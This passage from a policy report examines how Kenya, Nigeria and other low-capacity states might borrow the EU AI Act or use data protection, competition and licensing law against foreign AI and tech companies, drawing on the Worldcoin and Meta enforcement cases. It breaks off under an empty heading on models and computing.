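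These stricter duties are the part of the Act that corresponds to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Both cover what the most capable models can do and how their developers respond, but the EU's duties are law, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's four tiers correspond to the softer Bletchley clause on national risk-based policies. A parliament could therefore enact all four tiers and fairly claim to have followed that clause without implementing anything the declarations say about frontier models.

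Copying the threshold would be a mistake for most states. The Commission can adjust the number as training methods change, but a figure in a Kenyan statute stays the same until parliament amends it. Low-capacity regulators also cannot measure how much computing a foreign company uses. It is simpler to refer to the list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires the Commission to publish.

### Two forms of the Brussels effect

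The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. In its *de facto* form, companies follow EU rules everywhere because separate products for separate markets would cost more. In its *de jure* form, other governments write EU rules into their own law.

For frontier AI, the *de facto* form can help a country that has passed no law. A developer usually trains and tests a model once, so a safeguard it trains into the model to satisfy the Commission is also present when someone in Lagos uses it. Other parts of compliance do not extend beyond the EU. Incident reports go to Brussels, not Abuja, and a company can switch on a filter or a complaints channel in one region only. Companies can also avoid the rules by withholding products from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its models, citing the regulatory environment.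 A borrowing state gets the most value from copying the duties whose benefits would not otherwise reach it, above all the duties to give information and to report incidents.

Africa already has long experience of the *de jure* form, because most of its states have data protection laws that draw heavily on European models. Seychelles passed such an act in 2003 but never brought it into force. South Africa's parliament passed its act in 2013, and companies had until mid-2021 to comply. Kenya passed its Data Protection Act in November 2019 but had no Data Commissioner until a year later. Her office has since heard complaints and fined companies. Parliaments can copy a law in months, but finding people to enforce it takes years, and some countries never find them.

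Small changes to the copied text also matter. The EU's data protection regulation caps serious fines at €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Kenya's law also pairs a fixed sum with a percentage of turnover, but applies "whichever is lower", so the maximum fine stops growing once a company is large.

Borrowed law can also fit a new technology poorly. Latif (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a University of Nairobi briefing, points out that Kenya's act lets organisations collect data only for a specified purpose, while companies commonly train AI systems on data people provided for different purposes. The act's consent rules do not resolve this conflict. European regulators face the same problem but have more staff to work on it.

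### Kenya's bill, clause by clause

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill borrows the four risk tiers of the EU's AI Act and keeps their names: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored the bill, which the Senate published on 19 February 2026 and which had its first reading on 2 April, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026).

The bill uses the names of the EU's risk categories but omits the EU's lists of what falls under them. Clause 25, as reproduced by the law firm Oraro, describes unacceptable risk only as "systems that pose severe threats" and prohibits those systems without naming any. High risk covers systems used in whole sectors: healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. Read literally, that includes a hospital's appointment planner and an app that identifies maize disease. The EU lists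 particular uses within sectors, and farming advice is not among them.

Under the bill, the Cabinet Secretary, Kenya's equivalent of a minister, would supply the details later through regulations, which would also have to set out how companies conduct assessments, what qualifications the regulator's staff need and how large its administrative fines may be. The law firm Bowmans warned in *Kenya* (2026), its note on the bill, that businesses could not tell which tier their systems would fall into. Operating a system of unacceptable risk would be a crime from the day the act commenced, before the term had been defined.

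#### The Commissioner

A new Artificial Intelligence Commissioner would enforce the act. The Public Service Commission would advertise the post, interview candidates in public and send three names to the President, who would appoint one with Parliament's approval. Candidates would need a master's degree, ten years in a relevant field and ten years in management. Few people would qualify in a country with few AI specialists, though the degree may be in law or ethics.

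Latif considers the office's independence the bill's most important structural contribution. That independence is weaker than it looks, because the President could remove the Commissioner for reasons including incompetence, on the Cabinet Secretary's recommendation and after an investigation by the Public Service Commission.

The Commissioner could enter premises, demand records, summon witnesses and issue enforcement notices. The bill also lists sixteen functions for the office, including assessing risks, auditing systems, keeping a public register of high-risk systems, running test environments for start-ups, investigating complaints and teaching the public about AI. The office's money would come from the National Assembly, donations and its own earnings. Latif calls this funding entirely inadequate and notes that the Central Bank of Kenya, which does comparable technical oversight in one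 sector, has a budget in the billions of shillings.

Suppose 500 high-risk systems register and an assessor needs two weeks for each file. Reviewing them all once would take one officer 1,000 weeks, or more than 20 years. A team of five would need over four years, with no time left for complaints.

#### The penalties

Using a prohibited system, or deploying a high-risk one without the required assessment, could bring a fine of up to Sh5 million, up to two years in prison, or both. The same maximum applies to harmful synthetic media that use a person's likeness without consent. Failing to disclose information to users, breaching the ethical guidelines in a way that causes harm, or obstructing the Commissioner could bring a fine of up to Sh1 million, up to six months in prison, or both. Giving the Commissioner false information counts as obstruction, so the maximum fine for lying about an assessment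 is a fifth of the maximum for deploying a high-risk system without one.

The fines do not increase with company size, so Sh5 million might close a start-up in Nairobi but would hardly affect a foreign developer. The prison terms are also a greater threat to local directors, because a Kenyan court can jail someone who lives in Kenya much more easily than someone who lives in California. Oraro nevertheless judged the punishments reasonable, proportionate and sufficient to deter.

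The clause also contains a drafting error that could make it ineffective. Clause 35 creates the offences, but its penalties apply to offences "under section 34", and clause 34 only requires public bodies to comply with the act. The offence of skipping a workforce assessment refers to section 32, although the duty is in clause 33. Clause 22, on the office's budget, leaves a decision to the "Data Commissioner", an official under a different act, which suggests that somebody reused the Data Protection Act as a template. All three errors would be easy to fix.

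#### The missing half

The bill has no provision on foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on. Latif calls this the most significant structural gap in the bill. A Kenyan bank that builds a credit-scoring system on a foreign language model would have to assess risks, protect rights and keep records for five years. The company that trained the model, chose its data and knows its weaknesses would have no obligations under the bill. If a diagnostic tool misread a scan because of a flaw in the underlying model, the hospital would be liable rather than the developer.

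Bowmans instead expects the bill to bind both Kenyan and foreign companies if their AI systems operate in the country. The bill's definitions allow either reading. It defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system and places it on the market under their own name, without mentioning where they are based. A foreign developer that sells its own chatbot to Kenyans might therefore have to disclose the chatbot's limitations, though this is less likely for one that only supplies a model for others to build on.

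The disagreement matters less for frontier safety than it seems to, because even on Bowmans' wider reading, the bill would not require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, set a risk threshold or report a serious incident. A bold Commissioner might recommend regulations that classify frontier models as high-risk, but that tier's duties were written for hospitals and lenders.

Latif proposes a new part of the bill that would require foreign developers to disclose information and be accountable for models that affect Kenyan users. The briefing is a good starting point for a drafter but needs two corrections. It lists incident reporting as a duty of all developers of general-purpose models in the EU, but the AI Act requires it only for models with systemic risk. It also describes an EU AI Liability Directive as the link between the AI Act and compensation for victims, but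 that directive never became law. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

The other European text that Latif mentions, the revised directive on product liability, does exist, and it covers software in products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help the Nairobi resident in Latif's example, whose loan application an algorithm rejects because of a postal address. Latif is right that Kenya's bill creates duties without giving injured people a claim, but a drafter who wants to fill that gap cannot copy the solution from EU law.

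### What Kenya transplanted and what it adapted

In *Bridging global and local influences*, Onunga (2026), a lecturer at Turkana University College, compared Kenya's strategy and bill with the AI Act to separate provisions Kenya had copied with little change from those it had adapted to local conditions. Onunga classed the four tiers as copied and three provisions as adapted: human rights impact assessments for high-risk systems, a requirement to keep records for at least five years, and a single dedicated commissioner instead of reliance on existing sector regulators.

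Onunga's sorting is useful, but the provisions it classes as adapted are not necessarily lighter than the EU's. The AI Act requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights only from public bodies and some private deployers, but Kenya's bill would require one from every provider and deployer of a high-risk system. Under the EU Act, companies assess most listed high-risk uses themselves, while Kenya's bill gives conformity audits to the Commissioner's office. Both changes would add work in a country with fewer people to do it.

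Onunga finds that the European model relies on qualified technical auditors, places to test systems and well-funded supervisors, and that Kenya is short of all three. Onunga still favours a dedicated commissioner, because existing regulators cover only parts of an AI system's life cycle, but would have the office start with digital finance, healthcare and public-sector decisions and widen its scope later. The study also recommends finishing the national AI policy and the data governance policy before enacting the bill. CIPIT also objected to putting the bill before the policies, and thought it might be hard to implement as it stood.

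### The committee says no

The bill went to the Senate's committee on information and communication technology, which under the Senate's rules had until 2 May to report. But the public had until 5 May to send comments, according to Ngugi (2026), in *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*. At the end of August, the parliamentary monitor Mzalendo's page *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* still listed the bill as awaiting its second reading.

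Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that Kenya's Senate committee rejected the AI bill in October because it found the penalties too harsh and the compliance rules too heavy for a young sector. Many Kenyan AI firms are start-ups that adapt open-source tools on thin margins. Whitehead reported on 4 December that the committee had advised shelving the bill until there is a national policy, but this advice is not a final vote. If the Senate passed the bill, it would still need the National Assembly's agreement because it concerns county governments.

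A redraft can lower the penalties in a week if they are the problem, but if the committee's other reason holds and the bill should have come after the government's policy, redrafting won't help until the government adopts that policy. Neither reason concerns the missing half of the bill, the rules on frontier models, so a lighter version could pass next year and still omit them.

Anyone writing that version should work from the gazetted text, because Ngugi's October article mentions an "AI Authority" and fines based on turnover that don't appear in the clauses Oraro reproduced.

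### Nigeria's different draft

Nigeria's National Assembly published the *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025*, which covers AI in one chapter of a wider law on electronic contracts, digital signatures and online public services. It borrows less from the EU's structure and has no tiers, although the regulator may create them with the minister's approval. The regulator is an existing body, the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA).

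The bill's reach is clearer than Kenya's. Its duties fall on "artificial intelligence agents", a term that covers any person or organisation, in Nigeria or abroad, that develops or supplies AI systems people use or rely on in Nigeria. They would have to manage risks, keep records that an independent auditor can use, and cooperate with the agency. The agency could suspend activities that pose an imminent or serious risk. It could also accredit outside auditors, which is one way to address the shortage that Onunga describes.

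NITDA could fine a violator up to ₦10 million or 2 per cent of its annual gross revenue from Nigeria, whichever is higher. The fixed limit applies to firms with Nigerian revenue below ₦500 million, and it is a larger share of revenue for smaller firms. A start-up with revenue of ₦50 million could be fined up to a fifth of its annual revenue. Above ₦500 million, the 2 per cent limit applies, so a developer earning ₦50 billion in Nigeria would risk a fine of ₦1 billion. The agency would need to know a foreign developer's Nigerian revenue to calculate its maximum fine, but the developer may not readily disclose it.

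Nigeria's bill also includes remedies that Latif finds missing from Kenya's. NITDA could order a company to compensate the people it harmed or give up its profits from the violation, and courts could award damages. Kenyan drafters could borrow that section.

Nigeria's 2025 bill still has little on frontier AI. Its definition of an AI system includes large language models, so its general duties would apply to their developers, but it has no separate rules for general-purpose models, no dangerous-capability testing and no duty to report incidents to the agency outside its test schemes. Before an official quotes the bill to a company as law, the clerk of the National Assembly should confirm which stage it has reached and whether members have amended it.

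| | EU AI Act | Kenya's bill, 2026 | Nigeria's bill, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Four, with banned practices and high-risk uses listed | Four, with criteria left to regulations | None; the regulator may create them |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Yes, stricter above 10²⁵ operations | None | No separate duties |
| Regulator | The Commission for general-purpose models, mostly national bodies for the rest | New AI Commissioner | Existing agency, NITDA |
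| Developers abroad | Covered if they supply the EU market | Disputed | Covered expressly |
| Highest fine for a company | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | Sh5 million, plus administrative fines not yet set | 2% of Nigerian revenue or ₦10 million, whichever is higher |
| Compensation for victims | Left to other laws | None | By order of the regulator or a court |

### Is it worth borrowing?

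The simplest argument for borrowing is that the text already exists. A ministry with three lawyers could not write anything as thorough as the AI Act, and by copying it the ministry can also use the guidance, training material and eventually the court rulings on the original. Companies that already comply in Europe would find the local version familiar, and Kenyan firms that want European customers have to learn the rules anyway.

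Supporters also promise market access, and Kenya's data protection talks with the EU offer new evidence for it. On 16 November 2026 the two sides announced that they had concluded two years of technical talks on mutual data adequacy, in which each side accepts that the other protects personal data well enough for it to move freely between them. The EU commissioner and Kenya's Data Commissioner presented the arrangement as the first such partnership between the EU and an African country (McGrath and Kassait, *Joint press statement*, 2026). Once both sides formally adopt it, Kenyan outsourcing, finance and research firms could handle European customers' data without extra legal safeguards, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026).

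That is a real benefit of borrowing law, though it came seven years after the act and depended on a working regulator. Borrowing the EU's AI law doesn't offer the same benefit, because the AI Act has no procedure by which the Commission declares a whole country's AI law adequate. A Kenyan company that sells a high-risk system in Germany must meet the EU Act itself, whatever Kenyan law requires. Copying the Act's risk tiers into Kenyan law may make it easier for that company to prepare, but it doesn't give the company any market access it would otherwise lack.

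EU law is costly to implement, and the EU itself has postponed some of the duties that other states might copy. High-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Technical standards were late, and several member states had been slow to appoint their authorities. If Kenya had enacted its bill last spring with an early start date, a lender in Nairobi could have faced these duties before a lender in Frankfurt. The postponement did not cover the rules for general-purpose models, which already apply in the EU but which low-capacity states have tended to leave out.

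### Copying the form without the function

The development scholars Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for governments copying the outward form of a successful institution without its function. The term comes from biology, where a harmless snake may gain protection by looking like a venomous one. A state can similarly benefit from appearing to regulate AI, because donors, investors and other governments notice that it has an AI act and a commissioner, but few of them later check what the commissioner has done.

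A state can copy an EU law it cannot enforce without anyone acting dishonestly. A drafter with a deadline takes the best text available, a minister wants something to announce, and a donor can more easily report that a law was passed than that an officer was trained.

An assessor can look for these signs:

- cross-references to clauses that do not exist or concern something else, which suggest that nobody has read the text as a working law;
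- offences or duties that depend on regulations still unpublished two years after commencement;
- duties for auditors or laboratories when the country has none and the budget provides for none;
- an office whose annual report counts workshops and guidelines but lists no inspection, order or refused application;
- rules that bind every local firm while the companies named in the declaration are outside the law.

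Kenya's bill has the first, third and fifth of these, and its reliance on future regulations could lead to the second. Calling it mimicry on that basis would be unfair, since a bill has no office yet and committees exist to catch such faults. Kenya's data protection regime began as a largely borrowed text without a regulator. The early copying did no lasting harm because the government went on to appoint a commissioner and fund an office, and the commissioner's work helped persuade the Commission. An official who recommends a borrowed law should therefore attach the first two years' budget to it, and withdraw the recommendation if the treasury will not agree.

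### Four choices

A full statute on the Kenyan model gives the public one regulator to complain to and can protect people from bad local deployers, who cause most of the everyday harm. It also costs the most and needs the most regulations, and it does not implement a frontier declaration unless it includes a part on general-purpose models. It suits a state whose data protection office already inspects and fines fairly regularly. When this approach fails, the act is in force but no high-risk systems have been registered.

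**A short statute on general-purpose models** could cover any developer that has a model on the European Commission's list of systemic-risk models and either earns money in the country or supplies a public body, bank or hospital there. The developer would name a contact, send the regulator its published safety documents, and report any serious incident that affects the country when it reports the incident in Brussels. The minister would adopt the list by notice each year, so that a foreign body does not write domestic law.

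Such an act might have ten clauses and apply to perhaps a dozen companies, so one or two officers could manage the files. But the state would have little bargaining power. A developer that the EU can fine billions may ignore a letter from a small market, and threatening to block the model would mostly hurt the state's own hospitals and banks. Open-weight models are even harder to regulate, since a local firm can run one without dealing with its developer. If the files are still empty after a year, the act will have failed, and the regulator should then publish the names of the companies that did not reply.

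Amending existing law is cheaper and quicker. Parliament could add AI to a consumer act, give the central bank power to ask lenders which models they use, or change "lower" to "higher" in the rule that caps Kenya's data protection fines. The regulators already exist, and Kenya's draft policy includes a roadmap for such changes. But duties about dangerous capabilities do not fit naturally into a privacy or banking act. Amendments also split responsibility among regulators, who may each refer a serious incident to another.

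Waiting lets a state see how the EU's postponed duties work before copying them, and lets it finish its own policy first. But people can go to court in the meantime, and judges may then set the rules piecemeal, based on the facts of whichever cases come first. On 6 February 2026, iAfrica reported, Kenya's High Court issued an order on an urgent petition filed on the grounds that missing safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality. Waiting is defensible if the ministry writes down what it is waiting for and the date on which it will decide, so that the delay can be distinguished from neglect.

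A state with only a few specialists should probably start with amendments and have the short statute ready for when the regulator has staff to review the files. The tiers can wait until 2029, when European companies and authorities will have worked under the high-risk duties for a year or so and there will be evidence of what the duties cost and whether they detect problems. A state that has already enacted tiers need not repeal them, but it should start enforcement in one sector and add the clauses on general-purpose models before it claims that the act fulfils a frontier AI declaration.

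## Using existing law on foreign AI companies

Regulators can open cases against foreign companies without an AI act. Kenya and Nigeria have no such act, yet a Kenyan court has ordered a foreign company to delete the iris scans it collected in Kenya, and a tribunal has upheld a $220 million fine that Nigeria's competition authority imposed on Meta. Although these cases concerned personal data and market power rather than the capabilities of frontier models, they are the best evidence of how far an African state can enforce its laws against a company headquartered elsewhere.

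### What each law covers

Most states already have several laws that bear on AI, and each gives some official a power to use.

| Law | What the state can do with it | Frontier risks it touches | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Demand an impact assessment, stop the use of data, order deletion | Chatbots that leak personal data; training on residents' data | What the trained model can do |
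| Consumer and competition | Punish misleading claims and unfair terms; investigate a dominant supplier | False claims about safety; dependence on one developer | Poor testing by a developer that made no claims about it |
| Cybercrime | Prosecute people who commit fraud or break into systems | Criminal use of a model | A developer that had no part in the crime; most offenders abroad |
| Licences for banks, telecoms and hospitals | Make licence holders report the models they use and keep a fallback | Fraud, outages, wrong medical advice | The developer, which holds no licence |
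| Public procurement | Refuse to buy without safety evidence | Failures in public services | Private use of the same model |
| Tax | Charge foreign suppliers on local sales | None directly, though it can pay for staff | The developer's conduct |

None of these laws lets a regulator in Accra inspect how a developer in California trains a model, guards it against theft or tests it for dangerous skills. Data protection law comes closest. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilian users' posts or pay a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil that month. It then submitted a plan to inform users and let them object, and the authority lifted the order at the end of August. The order affected which data Meta could use, but Meta still decided how to test the resulting models.

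Regulators may be able to use consumer law to hold developers to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A developer that advertises its safety framework to Nigerian customers and then ignores it has arguably misled them. This argument is new, and a court might reject it. A regulator can prepare to make it with little effort by saving dated copies of what developers tell local customers.

Licences are probably the best place for a small regulator to start, because the companies they bind operate locally and want to keep them. A central bank can now ask every bank it licenses which AI models it uses, for what, and what would happen if the service stopped. Tax records can also show roughly how much the local market is worth to a foreign supplier that declares its sales there, although confidentiality rules may stop the revenue authority from telling other regulators.

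### Worldcoin's iris scans

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's irises. On 23 June 2022 Kenya's Data Commissioner told the companies behind it to restrict their processing for 60 days or until they had shown a lawful basis. They replied that they would carry on, according to the judgment in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (High Court of Kenya, 2025). They had not registered with the Commissioner's office, although the Data Protection Act requires it, and they gave people cryptocurrency tokens in return for the scans.

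The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan civil society organisation, went to court with four others in August 2023. CIPIT reports that on 6 September the Commissioner found two of the companies liable for breaching the right to privacy. On 5 May 2025 the High Court held that the companies had processed sensitive data without registration or a proper impact assessment, and that consent induced by tokens was not freely given. It quashed the decision to collect the data, banned further collection on those terms, and gave the companies seven days to delete what they held, under the Commissioner's supervision. Techpoint Africa reported that more than 300,000 people were affected. The Katiba Institute has since welcomed the deletion and credited the Commissioner with ensuring full compliance.

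The statute was clear on the main points, such as whether a company had registered, so the judge didn't have to assess the technology. The court also let organisations sue on other people's behalf, although only the people whose data is at stake can complain to the Commissioner. Allowing such lawsuits would help with AI harms that are spread over many people, none of whom has lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

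The companies, based in the United States, Germany, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, objected that they had not been served with court papers abroad. The judge rejected the objection because they had agents in Kenya collecting the scans and because their Nairobi lawyers had argued the case for months without raising it. Kenya's civil procedure rules allow service on a local agent who does business for a foreign party. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet may have no such agent, and a well-advised one would object to service at the start of the case.

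Deletion was also a better remedy than a fine. Kenya's cap on fines is so low that a fine would have had almost no effect on the companies, while the deletion order took away the data they had come to collect. Deletion would be harder to apply to a frontier model, because removing one country's data from a trained model usually means retraining it.

### Nigeria and Meta

In May 2021 Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) began investigating a new WhatsApp privacy policy. According to ARTICLE 19's *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024), Meta offered a settlement in April 2024 that the commission judged inadequate. That July the commission fined Meta $220 million under penalty regulations from 2020. Its findings included unauthorised transfers of Nigerians' data, discriminatory treatment, and tying and bundling, according to the law firm Templars (2024).

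The Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal upheld the fine on 25 April 2025 and set aside only one of the FCCPC's orders. According to the FCCPC (2025), the tribunal found that Meta had had ample opportunity to respond and confirmed that a competition authority may act on privacy, even in an industry with its own regulator. The FCCPC had worked with the data protection commission for 38 months, which helped keep them from contradicting each other. The tribunal awarded the FCCPC $35,000 for the cost of the investigation, or less than $1,000 a month, so a poorer regulator could not count on recovering its costs.

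Meta then said in court papers that it "may be forced to effectively shut down" Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria. Semafor noted that it did not mention WhatsApp. Nairametrics (2025) reported that the FCCPC called the threat "a calculated move" to pressure the commission. Meta had faced penalties for similar breaches in Texas, India, South Korea, France and Australia without threatening to leave, according to TRT Afrika's *Meta threatens to shut down Facebook, Instagram in Nigeria amid fine dispute* (2025).

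Meta stayed in Nigeria. The tribunal had given it 60 days to pay, but two months after that deadline its services were still running and neither side had commented on payment, according to Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine*. Although the commission had won its case, Meta was still negotiating an out-of-court settlement in September 2026, about 15 months after the deadline, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

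The Nigeria Data Protection Commission had a worse outcome. It opened its own investigation in September 2023, and on 18 February 2025 it ordered Meta to pay $32.8 million and to obtain express consent before using Nigerians' data for behavioural advertising. Meta sued, alleging an unfair hearing, and the judge refused to suspend the orders in the meantime. But on the day he was due to give his decision, the parties told him they would settle.

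The newspaper Premium Times later obtained the agreement, and its account appears on allAfrica as *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026). The commission set aside its orders and dropped the fine. Meta admitted nothing, paid the commission's lawyers and promised its "best endeavours" to improve its data protection measures. Data protection lawyer Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse pointed out that Nigerian law already required the main things Meta had agreed to do. A commission spokesperson defended the deal, saying it corrected breaches without damaging businesses.

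A settlement can be the right choice for a regulator with few lawyers, since it avoids years of appeals. In this one, the regulator gave up the requirements that an outsider could have checked, such as the order on express consent and a ban on collecting data about people who don't use Meta's services. It can still act on new breaches. In June 2026 it launched a two-year awareness and training programme with Meta's support (allAfrica, *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement*, 2026). One of the programme's aims is to strengthen institutional capacity, and it is awkward for a regulator to accept that help from a company it supervises.

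Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON's N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* reports that on 18 June 2026 the Federal High Court struck down the Nigerian advertising regulator's ₦60 billion fine on Facebook's Nigerian company, ruling that the regulator had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing. A court had held in an earlier case that only a court or the advertising tribunal could impose such fines. ThisDay's *ARCON vs. Facebook* (2026) reports a finding that matters more for AI, that the regulator had not proved the Nigerian company acted as Meta's agent. An AI developer's local sales office could make the same defence.

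The three regulators' penalties came to about $290 million. A court has cancelled one, a settlement has cancelled another, and the largest is under negotiation.

Private claimants have been quicker. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a rights organisation and five individuals sued Meta in Lagos in January 2026 and won on 25 September. The judge held that accepting terms of service is not consent to profiling for advertising, and gave Meta eight weeks to file an affidavit showing that its Nigerian operations comply with the law. He awarded the claimants $100,000 of the $200 million they had asked for, and Meta can appeal. *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta* (Agbo, 2026) reports that another Nigerian court, also in September, dismissed a privacy claim against Meta for lack of evidence. Evidence would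 be even harder to get in a claim against an AI developer, because most of it is on the developer's own servers.

### How much a market weighs

A company that faces a local rule compares the cost of obeying it with what it would lose by leaving. If a developer earns $2 million a year in a country and compliance costs $3 million, it will probably ignore the rule or withdraw. If it earns $200 million, it will comply. The company also considers that giving in to one small state invites others to ask for the same.

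Nigeria had 154 million active internet subscriptions in 2022, according to ABC News' *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million for violating data protection and consumer rights*. Leaving a market that large would be expensive for a company that threatened to do so. Rwanda, with about 14 million people, could expect a company making the same threat to mean it. Frontier developers also have less to lose in Africa than Meta, which sells advertising to anyone who wants to reach its users. Developers depend mostly on subscriptions and business customers, and there are fewer of those customers.

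Language models are easier to replace than social networks, which gives the state an advantage in dealing with AI companies. People cannot easily leave Facebook, because their friends and customers are there, but a bank can often switch language models in weeks. A government that has kept its public bodies from depending on a single model therefore has less to fear if an AI company threatens to leave.

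Small states can also act together without a treaty. If the data protection authorities of Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal sent a developer the same five questions on the same day, it would have to consider four markets at once, and one answer would serve all four. This requires few resources, but one government eager for a data centre can undermine the joint effort.

The developer's home government may also intervene. In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. The regulator should tell the trade ministry about a case before it becomes public. A rule that binds every developer, including Chinese and local ones, is easier to defend.

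### Reaching a developer with no local office

#### Duties triggered by effects

A law can apply to conduct abroad that affects people at home. Kenya's and Nigeria's data protection acts, for example, cover companies based elsewhere that process the data of people in the country. This approach requires few resources and removes the easiest way to avoid the law, which is to have no local company.

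It gives the state jurisdiction over a developer but no means of collecting from it. Courts in the United States generally refuse to enforce another country's fines, but are more willing to enforce a foreign judgment that compensates a private person. The $100,000 award in Lagos might therefore be easier to enforce there than the $220 million fine. A small state that relies on this approach should make it easy for injured people to sue, and should expect its fines to work mainly on companies with assets or customers in the country.

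#### A local representative

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies without a Korean office to appoint a representative in the country. A company counts as large if it has annual revenue of at least one trillion won (roughly $700 million), sales of AI services of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million Korean users a day. The representative deals with the government on safety matters, and the law treats the representative's breaches as the company's own. Such a rule would have settled in advance whether the local company answers for the foreign one, the question on which Nigeria's advertising regulator failed.

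The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period before it imposes any. Companies still have reason to comply because South Korea is a rich market. A smaller state could copy the duty but base the threshold on local users or public contracts, so that it applies only to the few companies that matter. To be useful, the duty must at least produce a named person who has to accept legal papers. It has failed if letters to the representative go unanswered, or if the representative is a law firm with no authority to speak for the developer.

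#### Conditions on market access

The strongest measure is to block a service until its supplier meets a condition. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's network X, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Malaysia restored access later that month and Indonesia in early February, after X had offered safeguards. Both governments already had powers over online content, so neither needed an AI act. British and European regulators were also pressing X over the same images, so the safeguards cannot be credited to the blocks alone. Indonesia and Malaysia are also richer than most African signatories.

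Blocking an AI service cuts off nurses and shopkeepers along with abusers. Determined users get round the block, and it does not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Nigeria blocked Twitter from June 2021 to January 2022, after the company deleted a post by the president. The government said that Twitter had agreed to register in the country and appoint a representative, but Premium Times found in 2026 that secrecy still surrounded the deal. A narrower condition is to bar a model from one use, such as bank lending or hospital triage, until its developer answers specific questions. The public can then keep using the service for other purposes, while the developer loses a few customers.

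#### Duties passed on through the deployer

A regulator can also impose requirements on the banks that use a foreign developer's model instead of on the developer. The central bank could forbid lenders to use an outside model for credit or fraud decisions unless the contract requires the supplier to report serious incidents, give notice before changing the model and hand over its published safety documents. Government buyers can ask for the same terms. The regulator needs no power over the foreign company and can inspect every contract domestically.

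Contract clauses are hard to obtain because most developers sell on standard terms. One bank in Kigali cannot change those terms, and if the regulator insists, the bank may lose a useful product that its competitors abroad keep. Developers are more likely to accept a common clause for the whole banking sector, especially if banks in several countries ask for it. With an open-weight model there may be no contract, so the regulator has to make the bank itself responsible for testing. If every contract contains the clause but no supplier has ever sent a notice, the banks have probably copied it in and forgotten it.

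A state with few specialists should regulate deployers first, because it can do so now under existing licences. It should then require the largest developers to appoint a representative, which needs an amendment to the law. It should reserve blocks for clear and serious harm, because a block risks a dispute that the state may lose.

### When enforcement goes wrong

A government can get press coverage for announcing a fine and then quietly write it off, as happened with Nigeria's data protection commission. An assessor should ask how much money was received, which orders the company has carried out, and when. Regulators should also check that the statute lets them impose a fine before they announce it, which the advertising regulator could have learned from the earlier ruling.

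Enforcement can also fall only on local firms. In September 2023, the month of its Worldcoin finding, Kenya's data protection office fined a digital lender, a restaurant and a school a total of Sh9.375 million. The breaches were real, but local firms are easier to find and slower to appeal, though some do. In November 2026 a Kenyan clinic overturned a Sh1.25 million privacy award over cameras on its premises, and the judge said that the act gives the regulator no express power to decide damages, according to Rijo (2026), in *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*. A yearly list of sanctions, sorted by whether the company is local or foreign, would show the pattern. If the list has no foreign companies and ministers still cite the total as proof that they regulate AI, they are using fines on local start-ups to show that the state is meeting the commitments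 it signed.

The greatest danger is that a government will turn these powers on its critics. Freedom House cites a 2024 case in which Nigerian police charged four journalists with cybercrimes over their reporting on corruption. A law against AI-generated falsehoods could be used the same way, since the official who decides what is false may be the subject of the story. Political direction also weakens legitimate cases. In July 2026, after a presidential directive, the FCCPC took on an investigation of Meta, Alphabet and X over their use of news content (Ncube, 2026, *Nigeria Media Probe Targets Google, Meta, X Over Pay*). The complaint may be sound, but the companies' lawyers can now argue that the president chose the targets.

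Drafters can limit the abuse of blocking powers by requiring a court order for any block longer than a few days, requiring that the reasons for each order be published, and keeping speech offences out of AI law. A ministry that wants these powers for frontier risks should be able to name the harm, the model and the company each time it uses them.

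## Relying on foreign developers and evaluators

A regulator that can bar a model from bank lending or hospital triage still has to judge whether the model is safe enough, and in a low-capacity state it will have to rely largely on foreign help to do so. Foreign companies supply the models and most of the computing, and they and a few foreign testers produce the safety evidence. In some countries a foreign government also pays for drafting the rules. A ministry can change suppliers if it has planned for the switch, and a treasury can take over a drafter's salary, but few states could replace the foreign safety evidence within a decade.

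### Models and computing

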